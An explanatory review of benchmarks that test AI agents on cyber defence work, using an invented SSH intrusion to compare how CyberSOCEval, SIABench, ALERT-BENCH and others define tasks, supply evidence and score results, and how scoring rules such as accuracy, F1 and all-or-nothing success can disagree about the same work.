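# Benchmarks for AI agents in cyber defence: overlapping tasks, incompatible scores, and end-to-end versus component-level grading

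## What does an AI agent do in cyber defence, and what is a benchmark made of?

A cyber defence benchmark is a standardised test of how well an AI system investigates attacks on computers and responds to them. In many organisations, this work belongs to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems and handles alerts. The newer benchmarks mostly test agents, which are language models that work through repeated steps, using tools such as a command line or a log search. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, manages its context and enforces limits. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for wanting such help: SOCs struggle to keep up with their alerts, a great many of which are false, and the evidence comes in many formats that each need their own tools.

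### One intrusion, from the first alert to recovery

Later sections return to the following invented case. A small company runs a Linux web server that its staff administer over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. At 02:10 one night, a script on a machine abroad starts guessing the password of an account named "deploy", five guesses a second, and the forty-first guess is right. The script downloads a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses the server's processing power to earn digital currency for someone else. It then adds a line to the crontab, Linux's file of scheduled tasks, to restart the miner every five minutes if it has stopped. Last, it copies a private key that an administrator left in the account's folder months ago. The key gives access to a second server, which holds the customer database.

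Most of this leaves telemetry, the logs and other records that computers, networks and security products produce. The login service records each failed and successful attempt, the scheduler logs the tasks it starts, and the firewall records connections to the mining pool, the outside server that hands out mining work. Because nobody reads all of this line by line, security software applies rules to it and raises an alert when a pattern matches. Elastic, which makes such software, publishes a rule that detects ten failed SSH logins followed by a success, for the same user from the same address, all within three seconds. The script in our invented example triggers this rule, but a patient attacker who tried one password a minute would not, so the absence of alerts is weak evidence that there was no attack.

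A second alert comes from the company's endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which monitors computers and can automatically block or undo malicious activity. It detects the miner and kills the process, but the crontab line restarts it within five minutes.

By morning both alerts sit in a queue with several hundred others. Triage means deciding which alerts are real and which need attention first. The analyst or agent can rule out an employee who forgot a password, because forty logins from a foreign address failed in eight seconds. The next step is forensics, which means reconstructing what happened from traces on disks, in memory and in network records. The investigator follows these traces from the login to the download and then to the crontab line. The theft of the key raised no alert, because an account copying a file it has permission to read looks like normal use. Finding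 the theft takes threat hunting, which means searching telemetry for intrusions that alerts have missed. A hunter who checks the company's other servers for logins from the same foreign address finds one on the database server, made at 03:02 with the administrator's key.

The company can now begin containment, which stops the intrusion from spreading. It disconnects both servers, disables the "deploy" account and withdraws the key. Removal means deleting the miner and the crontab line, and closing the way in, which was a guessable password. If the company only killed the miner, the crontab line would restart it within five minutes. Recovery brings the servers back from clean copies and confirms that they work normally.

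### The stages in official guidance

Incident response covers all of this work, from detecting an intrusion to containing it, removing it and restoring service. The current guidance from NIST, the United States standards agency, is revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. An incident is, roughly, an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks law or security policy. A single failed login is an event, while the night's events became an incident with the forty-first guess.

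The previous edition, from 2012, drew incident response as a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Revision 3 replaces the circle with six Functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which the guidance treats as part of general risk management. Detect, Respond and Recover cover incident response itself, and lessons from all six Functions feed continuous improvement. Nelson and colleagues explain that the model changed because incidents, once rare and over in a day or two, are now frequent and often take weeks or months to recover from.

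In the invented case, Detect covers the monitoring, the analysis of the two alerts and the decision to declare an incident. Respond covers a preliminary review to verify the incident and estimate its severity, then investigation, containment, eradication and notification. Notification matters here because a stranger has logged in to a customer database. The work SOC staff call triage therefore falls under both Detect and Respond, so two benchmarks that both test "triage" may test different decisions.

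The guidance is also relevant to designing a fair test. Nelson and colleagues recommend searching for signs of an intrusion on other potential targets as well as the machines known to be affected, and warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely. An agent that cleaned the web server without checking other machines would make this mistake. They also describe a trade-off between recovering quickly and leaving the attacker in place for longer to learn more. Two competent teams could settle that differently, so a benchmark that accepts only one response as correct could penalise a reasonable choice.

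### What ATT&CK labels describe

Benchmark builders commonly label their attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker tactics and techniques that the research organisation MITRE maintains. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a tactic as the attacker's goal, or the "why" of an action, and a technique as the "how". A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique, and a procedure is the particular way an attacker carried it out. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the part of the catalogue for company networks and cloud services has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

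The invented intrusion needs four labels, each with its own entry in MITRE's catalogue: *Brute Force* (2020), *Resource Hijacking* (2024), *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019) and *Unsecured Credentials*.

| What the attacker did | Tactic | Technique and sub-technique | Trace in the telemetry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessed the SSH password | Credential Access | Brute Force: Password Guessing (T1110.001) | Repeated failed logins, then a success from the same address |
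| Ran the miner | Impact | Resource Hijacking: Compute Hijacking (T1496.001) | A long-running process with high processor use; connections to a mining pool |
| Scheduled its restart | Persistence | Scheduled Task/Job: Cron (T1053.003) | A new crontab line, then an unusual program at fixed intervals |
| Copied the private key | Credential Access | Unsecured Credentials: Private Keys (T1552.004) | A login to another server with that key |

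The labels give people a shared vocabulary for attacker behaviour, but not a timeline, because MITRE leaves the tactics unordered and a single intrusion may not include them all. A match also doesn't prove malice. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, the catalogue's design document, give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that shows network settings. Attackers run it to learn where they are, and ordinary users run it when they have a connection problem. Cron also has legitimate uses, and the company's nightly backup probably runs from a crontab. Strom and colleagues add that ATT&CK is neither exhaustive nor a checklist, and that techniques alone are a poor basis for identifying the attacker, because many groups share them.

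The larger gap for benchmarks is that a label describes the attacker's behaviour, not the quality of the response. An agent could name all four techniques correctly and leave the crontab line in place. Some investigative work has no label. Jajodia and colleagues tagged their test questions by tactic but left the tag blank for questions such as which operating system the victim ran. The labels also change. In April 2026, version 19 of MITRE's catalogue split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026), so an older answer key may name a tactic that is no longer in the catalogue.

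### The parts of a benchmark

To turn the intrusion into a benchmark, designers have to preserve it in a fixed state and make a series of choices. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a very similar case, in which an attacker guessed an SSH password on a Linux host and left behind a cryptocurrency miner and a crontab entry.

The task is what the agent has to produce, which could be one answer ("which address guessed the password?") or a full report with a plan for repair. The wording of a question can give away part of its answer. Jajodia and colleagues found a training exercise that asked which address had carried out the port scan, a probe for open services. This revealed that a scan had taken place, so they changed the exercise to ask first whether there was any evidence of one.

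A benchmark also supplies evidence, which may be anything from a one-paragraph summary to a whole disk. Wang and colleagues supply a read-only snapshot of the disk, together with a security product's alerts, vulnerability scans and configuration checks. Because the agent can't change anything on the disk, their benchmark grades its plan for removing the miner without testing whether the plan would work. The agent examines the evidence with tools such as a command line, a query language for logs, or forensic programs. The harness enforces a limit on the agent's steps, time or spending.

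The answer key is the findings or answers that a benchmark treats as correct. For the invented case, it could have four entries, one for each row of the table. The key can omit something true that an agent finds, even though whoever staged the attack knows what the attacker did, unlike investigators of a real incident. For a long task, the designers may divide the key into checkpoints, each a finding or action that is graded separately. Wang and colleagues use 280 checkpoints across ten compromised hosts.

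A scoring rule is the procedure that turns an agent's output into a number. It is simplest in a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, where solving a challenge reveals a secret string that the grader checks against the correct one. An incident report has no such string, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. Wang and colleagues have three judges grade each task independently. The choice of rule can affect the score as much as the agent's work does. If an agent reports the password, the miner and the crontab line but misses the key, it scores 75% under a rule that counts findings and zero under an all-or-nothing rule.

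People quote the aggregate score, usually an average over cases, but it can hide incomplete results on individual cases. Wang and colleagues tested 23 models on ten hosts. The best model averaged 72.4%, but no model achieved complete detection and repair on any host.

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, which lets the model recall what it should have worked out. A combined benchmark runs several benchmarks or task families in one framework; some authors call it a "meta-benchmark".

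### Testing a model and testing an agent

The same intrusion can be used for two kinds of test. In a question-answering test, the model gets everything it needs in the prompt, such as thirty log lines and the question of which scheduled task restarts the cryptocurrency miner, and answers once. In a test of an agent in an environment, the agent gets the disk and a command line, but isn't told to check the crontab, which lists scheduled tasks. It has to decide where to look, run the commands, read the output and judge when it has seen enough.

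*DiagChain* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing attacks, describes the field's shift from static questions toward environments where models query telemetry under limits on turns or cost. Good results on static questions may not carry over to these environments. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents in general, lists ways a model with a strong static score can still fail as an agent, such as not making tool calls or hallucinating tool use. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent tests from its best-practice document because they raise further problems of reliability, harness design and test environment set-up.

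A test is an agent test if the agent has to find the evidence itself, whatever form its answer takes. Jajodia and colleagues ask questions, but theirs is an agent test because the agent must open network captures and memory dumps to answer them. An agent's score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness and budget, and changing any of them can change the score.

Agent tests also differ in how much of the work a single grade covers. End-to-end grading scores the result of a whole task, in which the agent's earlier mistakes carry forward. For example, an agent that starts from the two alerts succeeds only if the miner stays gone and the stolen key no longer opens the database server, and it gets no help if it never discovers the theft. Component-level grading scores one skill or stage separately, usually after supplying correct inputs. In the same example, the benchmark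 would give the agent all four findings and grade only its plan for removing what the attacker left.

### Who uses the scores

Researchers use scores to tell whether a new method beats an older one, and they can rely on another group's published score only if that group ran the same test under the same conditions. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the validity, reliability and reproducibility of existing benchmarks one of its four research questions.

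Jajodia and colleagues imagine a company that is overwhelmed by alerts and wants to adopt a language model, but has little way of knowing how reliable the candidates are or where they fail. If one vendor advertises 80% on its chosen benchmark and another advertises 60% on a different one, the company's security team learns almost nothing about which to buy. Developers compare versions of their own systems, and need to know whether a gain came from the model, the harness or a larger budget.

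Governments need scores that are comparable across laboratories to judge what AI can do for defenders, but they do not yet routinely have them. When NIST sought comments on a draft guide to automated testing of language models, open until March 31, 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

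## Which defence tasks do the benchmarks test, and why do they overlap?

At least fourteen benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test language models on defensive work. Most cover the middle of an incident, when defenders read alerts, logs and reports to work out what happened. Few cover the later work of stopping the attacker and restoring service. CyberSOCEval, CyberTeam, SIABench and CFA-bench show how much the tests differ even on similar work.

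### Questions about malware and threat reports

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, contains two multiple-choice tests. The first has 609 questions about malicious Windows programs. The researchers ran the programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records everything a program does. The model receives the record of one program, including its processes, files and network connections, and answers questions about it. The second test has 588 questions about 45 threat-intelligence reports, which describe attackers and their methods. The model sees each report as page images and may have to match an attack's steps to ATT&CK techniques or work out which group was behind it.

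Many questions have several correct options, and an answer counts only if the model picks all of them and nothing else. Models scored between 23% and 34% on malware, where random guessing would get about 0.6%, and between 43% and 53% on threat intelligence, where guessing would get 1.7%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores show how hard the questions were then but are a poor guide to how current models would do. Deason and colleagues corrected the malware scores in October 2025 after a group at Microsoft found a bug in the code, so the date matters when quoting them.

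CyberSOCEval gives the model all the evidence at once and never requires it to look for more, so it is not an agent test. Deason and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice only approximates work in which an analyst writes freely and decides when to act, but they chose it because the results are easy to repeat and interpret. They used Meta's Llama models to draft the questions, which human experts then checked and edited. They warn that using Llama this way may inflate its scores.

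CyberTeam, the benchmark presented in *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), is much broader, with 30 tasks and 452,293 samples from sources such as public vulnerability databases and threat-intelligence platforms. In nine tasks the model identifies who or what is behind a threat, in nine it analyses how the threat behaves, in seven it judges how urgent the threat is, and in five it recommends a response. The tasks form a chain, in which the model uses its findings about the attacker in its later advice on the response. CyberTeam scores the tasks with six metrics, including one for whether the model chose the right category and another for how close its text is in meaning to a reference answer.

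Meng and colleagues call this work threat hunting, but their sample input is a written account of an attack that somebody has already found. It describes how monitoring software flagged strange network requests, a user had opened an infected attachment, and the attacker went on to collect passwords. Hunters aim to produce such an account. In the invented case from the previous section, a model could do very well on CyberTeam's kind of task and still never find the 03:02 login to the database server.

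The paper also presents a method that guides the model through the tasks using fixed operations, such as extracting names and looking up security advisories. With GPT-5.1, this method placed a correct playbook, or response procedure, among the model's top ten suggestions in 92.7% of cases, compared with 90.5% when the model was simply asked to reason step by step. The gap was wider for writing code to fix a vulnerability, at 88.7% against 77.6%. When Meng and colleagues introduced random character errors into a tenth of the input text, scores fell by less than 5%. Rewordings that subtly changed the meaning did much more harm, which suggests that errors in a written account of an attack can mislead an agent that relies on it.

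### Investigating the evidence itself

SIABench, by Jajodia and colleagues, instead gives the agent raw evidence, including network captures, memory dumps, malicious files, phishing emails and server logs. It has 25 incidents with 229 questions, adapted from free exercises on three training sites for human defenders. The agent works at a Linux command line, where it can install extra tools, and receives the questions one at a time. Jajodia and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could match a junior analyst, who follows a senior colleague's questions and doesn't have to plan the whole investigation.

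They tested 11 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, correctly answering 81.7% of the questions in an average incident, with GPT-5 just behind at 80.7%. Yet Claude answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 in only 5. One reason is that later questions depend on earlier ones. An agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from a network capture can't answer questions about the PDF's contents.

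SIABench has a separate triage test of 135 alerts, 80 of them false alarms. For each alert, the agent gets a slice of network traffic, usually about 10,000 packets, and decides whether the alert is real. GPT-5 was right on 98% of the alerts from one source dataset and 97.1% of those from another. Models of 2025 came close to solving this kind of triage when somebody had already picked out the relevant traffic.

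*CFA-Bench* (De Santis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) narrows the evidence further, giving the agent a network capture and the ability to search the web. The researchers created 20 incidents by attacking 13 kinds of server software through known vulnerabilities and recording the traffic. The attack failed in five of them. The agent has to determine which service was targeted, whether it was vulnerable, whether the attack worked, and which CVE (an entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities) the attacker used. The captures contain only attack traffic, so the agent never has to separate an attack from normal use.

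Even so, the results were poor. De Santis and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in three agent designs. The best design named the right service in 42.3% of runs and the right CVE in 14.3%. It judged correctly whether the service was vulnerable in 42.8% of runs, although an agent that always answered "vulnerable" would have been correct for 16 of the 20 incidents. The published scores for judging whether the attack worked (13.3%, 23.5% and 17.3%) nearly match the agents' average step counts (13.3, 23.3 and 17.3), so they may be a misprint.

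*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a newer triage benchmark that gives the agent only one alert to start from. The researchers built it by replaying a four-day recording of a company-style network through a SIEM, a system that collects an organisation's logs and makes them searchable. The agent decides what to search for, then closes the alert or passes it to a human analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the recorded attack.

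Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs, and every one missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, even though an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse, and one design that did this corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In the researchers' own system, AIDA, one agent challenges another's decision and a third makes the final decision. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts.

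That last figure may partly reflect the make-up of the sample. Two detection rules, both for failed web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would miss 2.2% of the attacks and raise no false alarms, which is slightly better than AIDA. An agent couldn't know this pattern in advance, but success on this sample may not carry over to a network where attacks and normal activity trigger the same rules.

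### What the table covers

Four other benchmarks also test defence tasks. Tsegai and colleagues describe ExCyTIn-Bench as a test in which agents answer questions about an attack by querying tables of security logs. IR-Bench covers an incident from detection to recovery, according to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba and Nath, 2026), a survey of tools that could help police respond to cybercrime. The Cyber Defense Benchmark tests threat hunting, and *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) cites it in a study of what security agents cost. SecRespond, by Wang and colleagues, starts with a compromised disk. Dashes in the table mark details covered in later sections.

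| Benchmark | Stage tested | Evidence supplied | Form of answer | Size | Kind of score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberSOCEval | Malware analysis; threat intelligence | Sandbox records; published reports | Multiple choice | 609 and 588 questions | All-or-nothing accuracy |
| CyberTeam | Attribution, behaviour, urgency, advice on response | Written accounts of threats; database entries | Labels, text and code | 30 tasks, 452,293 samples | Six metrics, depending on the task |
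| SIABench | Investigation; alert triage | Network captures, memory dumps, files, logs | Short answers; real or false alarm | 25 incidents with 229 questions; 135 alerts | Questions answered, incidents fully solved; triage accuracy |
| CFA-bench | Investigation | Network capture of one attack | Four findings | 20 incidents | Success rate for each finding |
| ALERT-BENCH | Alert triage | One alert and searchable logs | Close or escalate | 1,247 alerts | Attacks missed and false alarms |
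| ExCyTIn-Bench | Investigation | Tables of security logs | Answers to questions | – | – |
| IR-Bench | Detection, containment, recovery | Machines from 12 scenarios | Instructions for someone else to carry out | 130 sub-tasks | Share of sub-tasks completed |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Threat hunting | – | – | – | – |
| SecRespond | Investigation; plan for repair | Read-only disk, alerts and scan results | Reports and a repair plan | 10 hosts, 280 checkpoints | LLM judges' grades for each checkpoint |

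At least six of the nine rows involve searching logs, captures or disks for traces of an attack, and more benchmarks of this kind keep appearing. *SIR-Bench* (2026) measures how deeply agents investigate, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) covers a similar task, and DiagChain, from the previous section, tests whether agents can reconstruct attacks.

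Almost as many benchmarks test threat intelligence. They include CyberSOCEval, CyberTeam and *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which follows the daily workflow of threat-intelligence analysts and found that models still had significant difficulty matching attacker behaviour to ATT&CK. CTIBench and its successor, AthenaBench, contain similar questions. Two benchmarks in the table test alert triage directly, and SecRespond also starts from alerts.

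A benchmark can appear under more than one title, so it's easy to count the same one twice. *Benchmarking LLMs in an Embodied Environment for Blue Team Threat Hunting* (2025) is an earlier paper on CyberTeam, and some newer papers cite only that version.

### Work that few benchmarks test

Most designs in the table use a recording or a frozen copy as evidence, so they can't test live containment, such as disconnecting the two servers in the invented case while the attacker may still be inside. In CyberTeam the model gives advice, and in SecRespond it writes a plan that nobody carries out. IR-Bench's tasks include containment and recovery, but as Sleeba and Nath explain, a person or a separate program has to carry out the model's instructions and report the results. *OpenSec* (2026) also tests incident-response agents, focusing on their calibration when the evidence is adversarial.

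The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) sorts its papers by application, and automated incident response accounts for 17% of them, behind log and traffic analysis at 22% and ahead of incident investigation at 13%. The shortage therefore isn't due to a lack of interest in automated response. Some of this work lets agents act, but in simulations. The survey describes a language-model agent that matched the strongest conventionally trained agent submitted to CAGE-2, a contest in defending a simulated network. Mistakes in a simulation do no real damage and are easy to count, but a simulation leaves out much of what makes containment hard, such as the customers who lose their service when a server goes offline.

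Coordination with people gets even less attention. No score in the table covers whether an agent asks permission before shutting down a server, or explains an incident clearly to the manager who must notify customers. The closest work in the survey is AutoBnB, which plays out incidents in a tabletop game and compares teams with one leader, no leader and a mixture of the two, but all the team members are agents.

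Sleeba and Nath examine a third neglected area, evidence that will stand up in court. They consider a police officer who arrives within the first hour of an attack, knows little about computers and has only a worried employee's description of what happened. Switching off a machine erases any evidence held only in its memory. The officer can also destroy evidence by deleting suspicious files or installing antivirus software, though both seem sensible.

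Sleeba and Nath asked the DeepSeek model in five different wordings whether to switch off a computer that might have ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment. Three answers recommended switching it off and two advised against it. Sleeba and Nath's reference answer is to leave the computer on, because its memory may hold the keys needed to decrypt the files. The five answers are illustrations and don't give an error rate. Sleeba and Nath also note that published advice conflicts, since some advisories recommend an immediate shutdown to stop the ransomware from spreading. Anyone building a benchmark on this question would first have to decide which advice the answer key follows.

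They find four gaps in existing benchmarks:

- The questions use technical language that a non-specialist officer wouldn't use, and nobody checks whether the answers are plain enough to follow.
- Average scores hide the cost of a single bad instruction, such as a wrong disk identifier that leads an officer to destroy evidence.
- The tests follow technical catalogues such as ATT&CK and ignore the procedures that police must follow.
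- Few tests check whether someone could reproduce the recommended steps and present the results in court.

The last gap matters outside police work too. An agent in the invented case might delete the miner and the crontab line as soon as it finds them. This is useful repair work, but the company may struggle to prove what the intruder did unless the agent first copied both and recorded when it did so. Sleeba and Nath argue for a new benchmark that would cover such cases, but they do not build one.

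### Why designers keep building similar tests

The best-documented cause is secrecy. Jajodia and colleagues write that real incident data is scarce because organisations treat it as proprietary, and that building a dataset from scratch takes expensive infrastructure and expertise. To get around this, De Santis and colleagues attacked their own servers, while Wang and colleagues studied patterns from 372 real compromised cloud machines and then staged ten new incidents. Tsegai and colleagues replayed a public recording, and Jajodia and colleagues combined training exercises with two public traffic datasets, one from 2017.

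The availability of data probably also explains some of the overlap. The benchmarks cluster around network captures, malware samples and threat reports, which are available to anyone. Records of how a company weighed the cost of taking a server offline are much harder to get. This explanation is an inference, since none of these papers attributes its choice of topic to the supply of data in general.

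Leaks of test material into training data also lead to new tests. De Santis and colleagues rejected several well-known traffic datasets partly because language models may have seen them in training. Jajodia and colleagues kept older material but reworded the exercises, renamed the files and ran a further check on exercises from after the models' training cut-off dates. Sleeba and Nath describe AthenaBench as an extension of CTIBench that draws new questions from sources that are still being updated. These precautions are sensible, but each produces scores that can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

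Tests can also become too easy without leaking. When GPT-5 gets 98% of a set of alerts right, the set can no longer distinguish it from a better model. Harder tests would be a natural response, but it is again an inference that designers build them for this reason. Tsegai and colleagues justify ALERT-BENCH by the need to test searching, and don't mention high scores on SIABench.

The papers describe different intended users. Jajodia and colleagues set the standard at the level of a junior analyst. Deason and colleagues want to give model developers a target and help security teams choose a model. Sleeba and Nath aim to serve police officers. These groups need different things from an answer, even about the same incident.

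Ease of grading also matters, at least for CyberSOCEval. Deason and colleagues required a fully automated test and left incident response and triage for later work, explaining that analysts' priorities are subjective and that it's hard to give a model enough realistic information about the business it is defending. The choice discussed in the previous section, between recovering quickly and watching the attacker for longer, raises the same difficulty. Questions with one correct answer are much easier to mark, so designers have a reason to keep writing them.

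A final cause, also inferred because none of the papers states it, is that researchers gain more from presenting something new than from extending someone else's benchmark. Several of the papers fit this pattern. Meng and colleagues introduce CyberTeam together with a method that does best on it. Tsegai and colleagues do the same with ALERT-BENCH and AIDA, and *CyberThreat-Eval* comes with its own agent framework. Researchers with a new method need a test that brings out the problem it solves, and the easiest way to get one is to build it, but that test may then suit the method unusually well.

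### How comparison tables support claims to be first

Three of the papers describe their benchmark as the first of its kind, and each claim depends on its wording. Deason and colleagues call CyberSOCEval the first open-source benchmark they know of that focuses on representative SOC work. The claim needs the word "open-source" because the security company Sophos had already tested models on log queries, incident summaries and severity ratings in 2024, but did not release the tests.

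Wang and colleagues call SecRespond the first benchmark for responding to an incident after a machine has been compromised. They support this with a table comparing eleven benchmarks on six features, all of which only SecRespond has. But the table also gives ExCyTIn-Bench a tick for testing what happens after a compromise. It is more convincing to claim that, among the benchmarks listed, only SecRespond combines a past compromise with a real disk to investigate. Two of the six features, grading by detailed criteria and use from a command line, concern how the test runs more than which defensive work it covers. The table leaves out CFA-bench and IR-Bench, both from 2025.

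SIABench's claim rests partly on how it classifies earlier work. In its comparison, SIABench is the only benchmark marked for security incidents. IRCopilot, the agent system released with IR-Bench, has the same mark but is listed as an automation tool. That is reasonable, since IRCopilot is mainly meant to respond to incidents, but it also came with its own 12 scenarios and 130 questions. The comparison omits CFA-bench and ExCyTIn-Bench.

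Meng and colleagues emphasise CyberTeam's size. Their table compares its 452,293 samples with 2,500 for CTIBench and 2,294 for SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. A large sample helps to detect small differences between models, but it doesn't make up for tasks the benchmark leaves out, and none of CyberTeam's samples includes a live network to search.

These tables may all be accurate, but their authors choose which rivals to include and which features to count. Each table is therefore better evidence of what its own benchmark contains than of what other benchmarks lack.

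### The case for variety

A good reason to have many benchmarks is that an agent can handle one kind of evidence well and another badly. On SIABench's hard network-capture incident, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all ten questions correctly and GPT-5 answered nine. On its hard memory incident, Claude correctly answered a third of the fifteen questions and GPT-5 just over a quarter. The size of the gap is uncertain with only one incident of each kind, but a benchmark built only from network captures would have missed it.

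The form of the evidence also affects how well models do. One CyberSOCEval question depends on a picture of malicious QR codes in a report. All six models that Deason and colleagues tested answered it correctly from the page images, but only one did from the extracted text. Given both, three were right, perhaps because the models relied too heavily on the text. On the benchmark as a whole, however, text gave better results than images, so a test in either format alone would misrepresent what the models could do.

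Triage is the clearest example. SIABench's near-perfect scores suggest that agents can judge an alert when they are given the relevant traffic. In ALERT-BENCH, agents sometimes searched for evidence, found nothing and closed an alert about a real attack, which can't happen when the evidence is supplied. The two tests use different alerts, so the gap in their scores doesn't measure the effect of searching. A company that plans to let an agent close alerts by itself would still want to see both scores.

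This argument supports variety in evidence and tasks, but not incompatible scores for similar work. SIABench and CFA-bench both test whether agents can explain an attack from a network capture, but SIABench reports the share of questions answered per incident, while CFA-bench reports a success rate for each of four findings. Even if both tested the same agent, nobody could tell from the results which set of captures it had handled better.

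## How do the scoring rules work, and how far can they disagree about the same work?

Suppose an attacker leaves 10 malicious artefacts on a company's machines, such as files, log entries and scheduled tasks. An agent investigates and flags 8 items. Six are correct, so the agent has raised two false alarms and missed four artefacts. It also answers five questions about the attack, each worth 100 points, and gets four right, one of them only after a hint that carries a 20-point penalty. Under common scoring rules, this work can score anywhere from 0 to 80%.

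### The rules and their formulas

The simplest rule is exact-answer accuracy, the share of questions that the agent answers correctly:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

SIABench uses this rule for the questions within each incident. Anyone with the answer key can recompute the score. But every question has the same weight, so naming the victim's operating system adds as much to the score as discovering a stolen key. A wrong answer also scores no lower than a blank, which rewards guessing.

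Under all-or-nothing success, a case scores 1 if the agent gets everything right and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark reports the average over its cases. The agent in the example scores 0. The rule suits work in which one omission undoes the rest, as when a responder deletes a miner but not its crontab line. The rule becomes harsher as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of ten findings right, and the chances are independent, it would complete about 35% of cases. A score of 0 doesn't show whether the agent missed one artefact or all ten, which is one reason designers add checkpoints.

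Precision and recall are based on individual flags. A correct flag is a true positive (TP), a false alarm is a false positive (FP), and a missed artefact is a false negative (FN).

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP) = 6 ÷ 8 = 75%

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN) = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

Precision shows how far an analyst can trust a flag, and recall shows how much of the attack the agent found. It is easy to raise either one at the expense of the other. An agent that flags every record in the logs has a recall of 100%, and one that flags only the most obvious artefact has a precision of 100%. Many benchmarks therefore combine the two in the F1 score:

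F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) = 12 ÷ 18 = 66.7%

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. The agent that flags one obvious artefact out of ten gets an F1 of only 18.2%, despite its perfect precision. As the second version of the formula shows, F1 gives a missed artefact and a false alarm the same weight. A company could reasonably disagree, since dismissing a false alarm might take an analyst ten minutes, while a missed artefact might let the attacker back in.

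The last rule comes from Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a public competition run by Splunk, a company that makes log-search software. Players search recorded logs to answer questions about an attack. *Beyond Success Rate* applies the competition's rules to agents, using 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total. After a wrong answer, the agent sees the next hint, if there is one, and can try again.

points = base points − cost of the hints used, if the agent eventually answers correctly; otherwise 0

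In the example, the agent earns 100 points for each of three questions, 80 for the one with the hint and nothing for the fifth. Its total is 380 out of 500, or 76%. The deductions separate an agent that knows the answer from one that finds it by trial and error, and they can change which model ranks first. In one set of runs in *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 earned the most points, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most correct answers.

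| Rule | Score in the example | Differences that the score doesn't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact-answer accuracy | 80% | How many hints or attempts the agent needed |
| BOTS points | 76% | Whether a question with no points had a wrong answer or none |
| Precision | 75% | How many artefacts the agent missed |
| F1 | 66.7% | Whether the errors were misses or false alarms |
| Recall | 60% | How many false alarms the agent raised |
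| All-or-nothing success | 0 | How close the agent came |

### False alarms, severity and delay

Recall alone can make a useful agent and a useless one look the same. AuditBench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, includes a triage test that draws on a large public recording of computer activity. All five models tested caught all five attacks, so each had a recall of 100%. But of 145 chunks of harmless logs, GPT-5 raised a false alarm on 12 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 116, so their F1 scores were 0.45 and 0.08. That difference could decide whether an agent helps a SOC that already can't keep up with its alerts.

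Some papers report a false-positive rate, which divides the number of false alarms by the number of harmless items. Because nearly everything in a log is harmless, this rate can make an agent look precise even when most of its reports are wrong. In another AuditBench test, on lateral movement (an attacker going from one machine to another), Gemini 2.5 Pro raised 33 false alarms in 61,121 log lines, a rate of 0.05%. But it found only 6 of the 19 real movements, so 33 of its 39 reports (85%) were wrong.

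None of the formulas accounts for severity unless the designers add weights. For the invented SSH intrusion from the first section, the answer key might list 45 records: forty failed logins, the successful one, the download, the start of the miner, the change to the crontab and the 03:02 login to the database server. An agent that flagged only the forty failed logins would have perfect precision, a recall of 88.9% and an F1 of 94.1%. An agent that flagged only the other five records would also have perfect precision, but a recall of 11.1% and an F1 of 20%. Yet the second agent would have found how the attacker got in, what they left behind and which other server is at risk, while the first would have found only that somebody was guessing passwords.

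BOTS gives its questions different values, but these are competition points and don't measure the harm a wrong answer would do. Weights for harm would be hard to agree on because the same server can matter much more to one company than to another.

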